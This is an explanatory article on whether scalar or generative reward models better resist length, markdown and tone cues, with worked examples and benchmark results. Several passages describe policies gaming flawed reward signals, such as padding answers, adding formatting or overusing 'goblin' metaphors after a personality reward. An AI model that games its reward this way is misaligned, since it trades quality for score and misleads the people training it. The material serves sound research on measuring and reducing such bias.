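# Scalar and generative reward models: which better resists length, formatting and tone

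## What are scalar and generative reward models?

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt so that another model can learn from the results. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people find useful. The two main designs are scalar and generative. A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. A generative reward model takes the same input and outputs its judgement as text, which can be a single verdict word or a page of reasoning that ends in a verdict.

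Both designs learn from comparisons between answers, and both can wrongly learn, for instance, that long, bulleted or cheerful answers are good. Many researchers expect generative models to resist this error better. They also take far more compute to run when they write out their reasoning, so developers have a practical interest in whether they really are more resistant and which part of the design is responsible.

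### What a reward model does in training

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to mark the better one in each pair, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Each such pair is a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected answer. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, which at this point goes by the name of policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the algorithm maximises

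$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

People take no part in that last stage. The policy writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. These scores are the algorithm's only information about quality. If the reward model scores answers slightly higher for exclamation marks, the policy tends to write more of them, even if no annotator ever cared about them. The drift penalty slows this change but doesn't correct its direction.

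OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. Staff traced this to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, user-selectable "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs for the same problems without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Although OpenAI had applied the reward only under that setting, creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. A later search also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

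OpenAI did not publish the architecture of that reward signal, so the episode is not evidence against either design. It does show that the effects of a small scoring error can spread widely. Excess length is harder to detect than goblins, because a policy that has learned to write answers a third longer than necessary leaves no particular word to search for.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair records only which answer won, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

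$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)=1/(1+0.368)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a judge would pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 5 points would give 0.993.

Training compares that prediction with what the annotators did. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

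$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the annotators chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. If they chose B, it is $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$. The training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 if A won and 0.73 if B won. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it.

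Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

The loss also doesn't account for why an answer was chosen. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of the training pairs, because thorough answers often run long. A reward model that scored only length would rank 70% of the pairs correctly, and the loss would fall as it learned to do so. The model can learn any feature that correlates with being chosen, and it is likely to learn easily detected ones early.

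### How a scalar reward model produces its number

Scalar reward models are also called classifiers or discriminative reward models. Lambert describes the standard way to build one, which starts with a pretrained language model called the backbone.

The software joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it through the backbone. At each token the backbone produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The software keeps only the hidden state at the last real token, usually an end-of-text marker, because a model that reads from left to right has taken in the whole answer only by then. A new linear layer multiplies each entry of that hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward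 Model?*, write it as

$$r(x,y)=\langle \mathbf{u},\,\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle$$

with $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ for the hidden state and $\mathbf{u}$ for the weights. The new layer is tiny compared with the backbone, but training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts both. Lambert notes that practitioners usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass through the network. The two answers in a pair go through separately, and only their scores are compared, in the loss. Researchers call this pointwise judging. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, object that this design reduces a complex evaluation to one number and leaves the backbone's ability to write and reason unused. Pointwise judging is common for scalar models but not necessary. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward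 Models*, also describe discriminative models that read two answers together, and others that output a separate score for each aspect of quality.

### The forms of generative scoring

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer instead of adding a new one. That layer assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the developer reads the judgement from its output. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes both written critiques and bare token probabilities as generative, so the label covers models that behave quite differently.

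With a **pointwise verdict token**, a generative reward model is given a question and one answer and asked whether the answer is good. The score is the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes" as its reply. This is close to a scalar model, because the network runs once and produces one number for one answer. Razin and colleagues extended their analysis of scalar models to this form and found that their main conclusions still held.

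**A pairwise verdict token.** Here the prompt contains an instruction, the question and both answers, and the model replies with "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give the training loss for a pair whose first answer is the better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_g=-\log \pi_\phi(w=\text{A}\mid s),\qquad s=[c,\,x,\,y_a,\,y_b]$$

In this formula, $c$ is the instruction, $w$ is the next token and $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model's probability for that token. The reward model is trained to predict the next token, as the original language model was. With label smoothing, a common way of softening the labels, the loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss plus a regularising term.

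A verdict on a pair is not yet a score, and reinforcement learning needs one for every answer the policy writes. Wang and colleagues' solution in *GRAM* is to generate a reference answer and ask how likely the new answer is to beat it. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, a fault known as position bias, so they ask twice, with the order swapped:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\phi(w=\text{A}\mid s')+\pi_\phi(w=\text{B}\mid s'_T)}{2}$$

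The string $s'$ shows the new answer before the reference, and $s'_T$ reverses the order. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 in the first order and "B" a probability of 0.60 in the second, the new answer scores the average, 0.70. A model that gave "A" a probability of 0.90 regardless of content would produce (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50, which is the right score for a judgement that contains no information.

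The score is relative to the reference. If the reference is very weak, every candidate scores close to 1 and the differences among them shrink. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where the reference is the current policy's most predictable answer and so changes as the policy improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the conversion can also be reversed. Mahan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the odds of beating the reference equals the difference between the two underlying scores. For the pair above, $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1.0$, which is the original gap.

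Direct-verdict models output only a verdict token and, like scalar models, need no further text. Wu and colleagues' version reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" in one pass, which they treat as a kind of scalar judgement inside a generative model. Direct-verdict models therefore differ little from scalar ones.

A reasoning reward model writes an assessment of the answers before giving its verdict. Its prompt can include explicit instructions about what to ignore. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat assistants. It asks the judge for a short explanation before the verdict and instructs it not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers.

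An off-the-shelf language model can follow such a prompt, but developers increasingly train the judge as well, and the difficulty is that preference data contain verdicts and no reasoning. Mahan and colleagues tried several ways round this. One was to show a language model the correct verdict, have it write a justification, and then train the judge on justification and verdict together:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\phi(r\mid x,y_1,y_2)-\log\pi_\phi(I\mid x,y_1,y_2,r)$$

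where $r$ is now the written reasoning and $I$ the verdict. Another was to let the judge write its own reasoning many times over and keep only the attempts that reached the annotators' verdict. A further variant also made use of the failures, training the judge to make the successful attempts more likely than the unsuccessful ones. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the judge itself, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. All of these methods check the verdict. None checks whether the reasoning was sound.

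Getting a usable score out of such a model is harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues report in *RRC* that once the reasoning comes first, the probability of the verdict token tends to collapse. By the time the model reaches the verdict its own text has more or less settled the matter, and a narrow win looks much like a crushing one. Their remedy is to drop the probabilities and count wins. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge compares them with each other, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. With four answers, the reward of the first is

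$$r_1=\alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\,y_1\succ y_2\,]+\mathbf{1}[\,y_1\succ y_3\,]+\mathbf{1}[\,y_1\succ y_4\,]\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first answer to the second, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If the verdicts are consistent, the four rewards are 3α, 2α, α and 0. But a judge may put the first answer ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, and the third ahead of the first, so the method also includes repeated votes and a procedure for breaking such cycles.

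**A numeric score written as text.** The judge reads one answer and writes a score, such as "7" out of ten, with or without an explanation. Zhong and colleagues class such judges as generative models. The score can be used directly, but it is coarse. If a judge gives most decent answers a 7 or an 8, many answers tie and the training algorithm has little to learn from.

These reward models differ in what they output and how many answers they receive at once, two properties that people often conflate. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) classifies reward format (scalar, critique or implicit) separately from scoring pattern (pointwise or pairwise). A finding about pairwise reasoning models may therefore not apply to a generative model that receives one answer and outputs "Yes".

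### Implicit reward models, a third kind

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of training the policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reward model. A policy trained in this way nevertheless contains a score, which anyone can read out by comparing the probability it gives to an answer with the probability that its reference model gives to the same answer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

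An answer that training has made twice as probable scores $\beta\ln 2$. A model used in this way is called an implicit reward model. It has no scalar layer, and it is not prompted to judge the answer or write a verdict. Its score is the sum of contributions from each token in the answer.

Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit models on the same preference data, with the same loss and from the same six language models. The scalar models held up better under surface changes, when the test answers were paraphrased or translated into another language. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that this is because raising an implicit model's score for one answer may not raise its score for a paraphrase of that answer, and may even lower it. The implicit models did as well or better when the test moved to mathematics and code.

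They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models lag because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding closed routes through a graph, their implicit models could not produce any correct routes but recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the scalar models.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models by varying the style of answers separately from their correctness. When no reference model is available, it sets the reference probability in the formula to 1. The score is then the log-probability of the answer alone. Nearly every extra token lowers that, so the score tends to fall as answers get longer, whatever they contain.

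Papers disagree on how to classify implicit models. Liu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and the multilingual benchmark *M-RewardBench* (2024) treat them as a separate type. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies them as discriminative. Wu and colleagues instead group them with generative reward models, listing at least six models with "DPO" in their names under that heading in their full table of RM-Bench results.

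Averaging the six models in that group gives a misleading picture of generative judging, which may look better or worse than it is. On pairs where style works against the better answer, one of the six scored 25.4%, below every scalar model in the table, and another scored 69.6%, above all of them.

### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that can change its score without changing its quality. For example, a reward model might score two invented answers to the question of which planet is closest to the Sun. One is "Mercury." The other is "Great question! The closest planet to the Sun is Venus, a truly fascinating world!", with "Venus" in bold. If the model gives the second, wrong answer a higher score, it has either missed the error or rewarded the enthusiasm, bold type and extra words, and we can't tell which from this pair alone. Shortening the second answer to "Venus."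 leaves it just as wrong, so any difference between the scores of the long and short versions comes from surface cues.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with real scores. Liu and colleagues gave a scalar reward model with an 8-billion-parameter backbone three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the explanation false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised it to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply about a 54% chance that the padded false version would be preferred to the correct one. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows how little of a score may depend on whether an explanation is correct.

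*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five such cues: length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that also occur in the prompt. None of these is a fault in itself. A request for a detailed explanation deserves a long reply, and numbering often makes a list of steps clearer. These cues become a problem when the reward model keeps rewarding them after they stop correlating with quality.

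### Why generative models might resist them

There are three usual reasons for expecting generative reward models to do better here. All three are hypotheses, and each has something against it.

Researchers most often cite pretrained knowledge as the reason a generative judge might be more robust. A language model already knows a good deal about planets and physics, and a generative judge keeps using all of that knowledge in the way it learned during pretraining. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues also argue that the ranking loss is so strong a signal that a capable backbone can easily overfit to it, whereas reading an instruction and two answers in one sequence is a noisier, harder task that pushes the model to generalise. On the other hand, a generative judge learns from the same preference pairs, and if annotators favoured long answers, "A" and "B" can encode that preference as well as a number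 can. Implicit reward models also keep the language model's original output layer, yet they rely on superficial wording more than scalar models do.

Pairwise judging has a different advantage, which is that the judge sees both answers at once. It can compare the two short descriptions of Schrödinger's cat directly and find the one word that differs, whereas the scalar model had to score each description separately and reflect that word in the difference between the scores. But seeing both answers also makes it obvious which is longer, and it introduces position bias, which a model that reads one answer at a time cannot have.

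A judge that writes before it decides can work through a calculation, check a claim, or recall that the user asked for something brief, but it may not do so. Mahan and colleagues show two judges comparing answers to a request for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark." The other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained language model reasoned at length and credited the second answer with a more comprehensive and specific list. A judge that they had trained on preference data noted that the user had asked for two species and chose the first answer. Both judges reasoned, but only the trained one used the instruction, so the training mattered more than the writing, at least in this example.

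A direct-verdict model shares the pretrained output layer, can see both answers, and writes no reasoning, so it is the obvious control for telling these explanations apart. Most published comparisons lack this control or change other things at the same time. Wu and colleagues, for instance, compare their model with a strong scalar model on the same Qwen3 backbone, but the scalar model was trained on 20 million annotations and theirs on 20,000.

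## How do tests separate substance from style?

The Mercury and Venus answers differ in both content and style, so a useful test has to change one and hold the other constant. Researchers either compare a correct answer with a wrong one while varying the style of each, or rewrite a single answer without changing its meaning and measure how much the score changes.

### How RM-Bench is built

For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues start with a prompt, a correct answer and an answer with a subtle error. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers for most prompts. Older tests often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well just by recognising how strong models write.

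By default GPT-4o writes long answers in markdown, a lightweight markup for headings, bold type and bullet points, and the researchers used these answers as the most heavily styled version. They then had GPT-4o remove the markdown without changing the content, which gave a long plain-text version, and summarise that text to make a concise version. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct answer has the richer style in three pairs (Easy), the styles match in three (Normal), and the wrong answer has the richer style in three (Hard). Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

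The prompts cover four domains. The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to assistants. Liu and colleagues kept those whose answers depend on facts, then showed GPT-4o many examples of true sentences being made false so that it would plant an error in its own correct answer. Annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the planted error was an error. The paper reports 183 remaining prompts in its text and 129 in its table of statistics, but the published chat accuracies fit 183. For example, a Hard accuracy of 33.88% is 186 wins in 549 pairs (three for each of 183 prompts), and no whole number of wins in the 387 pairs from 129 prompts gives that percentage.

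The errors in the maths and code answers were GPT-4o's own, not planted. The model attempted each problem several times, and each attempt was marked right or wrong using known answers or automatic tests. Only problems with both right and wrong attempts were kept, which left 529 items from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 228 from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming tasks.

The 441 safety items come from existing collections of prompts that test refusals. In 157 of them, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct answer helps while the wrong one refuses. In the other 284, the request is harmful and the correct answer refuses. An uncensored version of Llama generated the harmful replies, so the two answers to each of these items come from different sources.

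*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the official scoring code, which pools the two safety groups by number of examples and then takes the unweighted mean of the four domains. Each chat prompt therefore counts almost three times as much as each maths problem. The headline average is the mean of the Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies.

The pressure from style also varies a good deal by domain. In the chat pairs with the largest length mismatch, a concise correct answer of about 40 tokens is compared with a wrong markdown answer of about 489. In code, the same comparison is 503 tokens against 658, so a model may look robust on code only because the pressure from style is weaker there. Normal pairs match in style but only roughly in length. For example, the long plain-text chat answers average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right.

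### A worked example

Suppose an invented scalar model gives every correct answer 1 point more than its wrong counterpart for content. It also adds a style bonus of 0 for a concise answer, 0.7 for long plain text and 1.4 for long text with markdown. Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the correct answer's gives nine margins:

| Correct answer's style | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long with markdown |
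|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 (Normal) | 0.3 (Hard) | −0.4 (Hard) |
| Long | 1.7 (Easy) | 1.0 (Normal) | 0.3 (Hard) |
| Long with markdown | 2.4 (Easy) | 1.7 (Easy) | 1.0 (Normal) |

The model scores the correct answer higher in every Easy and Normal pair. It also does so, narrowly, in two of the three Hard pairs. In the third, which pairs a concise correct answer with a wrong answer in full markdown, it scores the wrong answer higher. If every prompt gave these results, the model would score 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 66.7% on Hard, for an average of 88.9%. The style gap, Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, would be 33.3 points.

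If the bonuses stay the same and only the lead for content changes, the model loses all three Hard pairs with a lead of 0.5 and wins all three with a lead of 2. Its Hard accuracy rises from 0% to 66.7% to 100% as the lead grows, although its preference for markdown doesn't change. Hard accuracy therefore measures how strong a style preference is relative to the model's ability to detect the error. This matters for comparing scalar and generative models, because a judge that is better at finding mistakes will score higher on Hard pairs even if its preference for bullet points is just as strong.

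### Reading Hard accuracy and the style gap

A reward model that wins fewer than 50% of Hard pairs does worse than chance, but usually not because it has its facts backwards. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the original RM-Bench results, won 46.6% of Hard pairs but 74.7% of Normal pairs, where the styles match. It can often find the error when style is equal, but on more than half of the Hard pairs the wrong answer's style outweighs the error. On those pairs, a policy trained on its scores would get a higher reward for the wrong answer.

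The 46.6% average, slightly below chance, also covers very different domains. The model judged 33.9% of Hard pairs correctly in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, all far below chance. The average therefore implies about 93% in safety, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't.

The style gap also needs careful interpretation, because a model that is bad at the task can have a small gap. The table compares two real reward models from Liu and colleagues' results with two hypothetical ones, one that flips a coin and one that judges only style and guesses when the styles match.

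| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Style only | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 52.5 | −6.0 |
| Tülu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 71.5 |

The two real models have almost the same average, and neither does much better than guessing when the styles match. SteerLM-70B has a small overall style gap because its opposite style preferences in chat and maths nearly cancel. In chat it did 27.5 points worse on Easy pairs than on Hard ones, which means it favoured the plainer answers, while in maths it did 24.0 points better on Easy pairs.

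A gap can also shrink without the model getting better at judging content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues retrained a scalar model on reweighted preference pairs and cut its style gap from 45.2 points to 17.0. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the average barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%). On harmless prompts that sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell by 44 points. The model had lost some of its bias towards length and had overcorrected on those prompts.

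RM-Bench varies only length and markdown, so it doesn't test the effect of tone. Liu and colleagues list other biases it leaves out, including one reward model's strong preference for code without explanation and the possibility that stock phrases such as "think step by step" raise scores. They describe checking the original answers but not the restyled ones, and a summary can easily drop the sentence that contained the error.

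### RewardBench and its giveaway in the maths pairs

RM-Bench builds on RewardBench, an earlier and widely used test that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Many of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak one's, and good reward models judge nearly all of them correctly. The Chat-Hard section is harder. Of its 456 pairs, 319 are adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a set designed to fool language models acting as judges. The rejected answer in these pairs is typically a good answer to a similar prompt, either found or generated, so it reads well but answers a slightly different question. Mahan and colleagues' example about two ocean species also comes from RewardBench.

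Reward models do fail on these pairs. Starling-RM-34B, a scalar model, ranked 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs correctly but only 31.3% of the largest adversarial group. However, Chat-Hard doesn't show which cue caused such failures, because it doesn't include the same answer written in several styles. A model may have preferred the rejected answer for its length, formatting or confident manner, or may just have missed the change of subject.

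In the 447 maths pairs, a formatting cue helps the reward model instead. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct solution always puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that had learned to favour boxes could therefore get every pair right without checking the working. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

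*AceMath* (2024) describes another way that style can give away the correct answer in *RewardBench*'s maths pairs. People wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A later test, RewardMath, compares a GPT-4 rewrite of the correct solution with nine wrong ones. Most reward models scored about 30% or lower. Chance is 10% with ten candidates, so this isn't comparable with 95% on pairs, but the drop is large enough to suggest that style contributed to the earlier scores.

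### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with groups of four answers, one correct and three wrong, so guessing earns 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots. The final score is the plain average of the scores in six domains: factuality (475 prompts), following precise instructions (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102).

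Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that beats any one wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent.

The focus prompts build on Chat-Hard. A language model alters the user's question, and answers to the altered versions serve as the wrong answers. Each precise-instruction prompt includes a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u. For these prompts, Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model, which keeps the general quality of the writing roughly equal. Across the whole benchmark they used 20 models, partly because they found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own backbone. A test with answers from only one model could accidentally reward or punish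 this surface preference.

The ties domain is unusual because the size of the scores matters as well as their order. It uses questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The order is correct, but the gap between the two good answers is 1.5 points, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.5. Malik and colleagues penalise this because training on these scores would push the policy more strongly to prefer "red" over "green" than "green" over "brown".

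This test also scores generative models under slightly different rules from scalar ones. A generative model picks the best of the four answers and, in a separate run, rates each answer from 1 to 10, with partial credit for tied ratings. The published score is the better of the two results. A scalar model is scored by only one method, so small leads for generative models on this test deserve some caution.

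RewardBench 2 has no matched styles, so it can't measure a style gap. Its average is more useful for checking whether a model that narrowed its gap on RM-Bench got worse elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used it this way in *Patterning in Practice*, where their debiased model lost 1.4 points.

Language models also supplied some of the labels. For factuality, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was accurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed and only spot-checked the rest. If both judges miss an error, the faulty answer is labeled correct, and a generative reward model that tends to miss the same errors will probably agree with the label. Discarding the disagreements may also have removed many of the hardest cases.

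Building this domain also showed that reward models detected errors induced by a system prompt more easily than errors that models made naturally. RM-Bench's chat errors are planted, so its chat scores may overstate how well a reward model would catch natural errors.

### Rewriting an answer while keeping its meaning

The other approach needs no wrong answer. A researcher takes an answer $y$, produces a version $\tilde{y}$ with the same meaning and a different surface, and measures

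$$\Delta=r(x,\tilde{y})-r(x,y)$$

An ideal reward model would give a $\Delta$ close to zero. Researchers call a rewrite that changes only the style a counterfactual, because it stands in for the answer the writer would have given in a different style.

In the worked example, turning a concise answer into a markdown one gives a $\Delta$ of 1.4 on every prompt, including those where the lead for content is 2 points and RM-Bench would report 100% on Hard pairs. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so comparing 1.4 with another model's shift means little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift of 1.4 predicts that a judge would prefer the markdown version about 80% of the time, although the two versions make the same claims. A pairwise generative model does not score each answer separately, but it can compare the two versions directly, in both orders. An unbiased judge would split its verdicts evenly.

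No rewrite keeps everything the same, however. Wu and colleagues, in *reWordBench*, give the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which leaves its meaning alone but arguably makes its style worse, so that a slightly lower score would be fair. They therefore apply the same change to both answers in a pair and ask whether the ranking survives:

$$\mathbf{1}[\,r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_r)\,]=\mathbf{1}[\,r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c)>r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r)\,]$$

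The tilde marks a rewritten text, and some of the changes also alter the prompt. The benchmark applies 28 changes to RewardBench items, ranging from fixed templates, like the quotation marks, to paraphrases, typos and changes specific to code or maths. It measures the drop in accuracy after each change.

Changing both answers in the same way can hide a consistent bias. If both gained markdown, the invented model would add 1.4 points to each, so its ranking would never change and it would pass the test despite its bias. Rewriting both answers does reveal brittle models, whose judgement shifts unpredictably with the wording. To detect a steady preference for a cue, a test has to change only one answer, as RM-Bench's Hard pairs do, or compare raw scores.

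*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, also used rewriting to defend its own data. A language model rewrote every answer with new vocabulary and syntax, and the paper concluded that reward models' preferences persist under paraphrasing and don't depend on surface templates. This is good evidence that the preferences don't depend on giveaway phrases, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on length, because a paraphrase of a long answer is usually still long.

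The rewriter is also a source of error. A language model asked to shorten an answer may drop a caveat that the user needed. A reward model that then lowers the score has judged correctly, but the test counts it as biased. For some automatic changes, such as translating a text into Spanish and back, Wu and colleagues required only a similarity score of at least 0.7 with the original, and they inspected the results by hand.

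## Which kind scores higher when style works against the better answer?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, on RM-Bench. Most did no better than chance on the Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. The 46.6% Hard accuracy in their abstract is for one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but it is fairly typical. Of the 18 scalar models in their top 20, 12 chose the better answer in fewer than half of the Hard pairs, and the best, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, did so in 56.1%.

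Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should let a developer set length aside. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for short and long versions of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers got clearly higher correctness scores, whatever their length, only for safety prompts, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't. In maths and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so a separate verbosity score would do little to help the model pick the right answer.

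All of these models were scalar or implicit, so the 2024 results could not show whether a written verdict helps. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds by training one scalar and one implicit model on each of four preference datasets. The implicit models averaged 2.0 to 5.3 points higher when the scoring formula included the reference model. Without it, they scored below the scalar models on all four datasets.

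### Scores since 2024

Generative judges first appeared in the rankings in 2025, when Chen, Li and colleagues scored a range of them alongside scalar models in *RM-R1*. They reran models where they could and otherwise copied published figures. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, and Wu and colleagues later extended the list. The table below draws on all three papers and leaves out the implicit models. Both later papers swap the scores of the 14B and 32B DeepSeek-distilled RM-R1 models, so the table takes those scores from *RM-R1*.

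| Model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scalar | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Generative, no long reasoning | 85.6 | 73.7 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 29.1 |
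| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Generative, no long reasoning | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative, no long reasoning | 83.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 75.2 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Reasoning | 84.6 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 72.7 | 27.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-14B | Reasoning | 82.6 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 76.1 | 13.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-14B | Reasoning | 86.2 | 83.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 11.8 |
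| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-32B | Reasoning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 12.8 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 | 85.9 | 14.4 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoning | 81.1 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 82.1 | −3.2 |

Generative judges without long reasoning gain little over scalar models on Hard pairs. GPT-4o and Skywork-Critic beat Nemotron by only 2.6 and 0.4 points. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to judge without further training, scores 54.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 45.9%, about the same as the weaker scalar models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores highest in this group. The stronger reasoning models score between 74% and 78%, around 20 points above Nemotron and 30 above INF-ORM.

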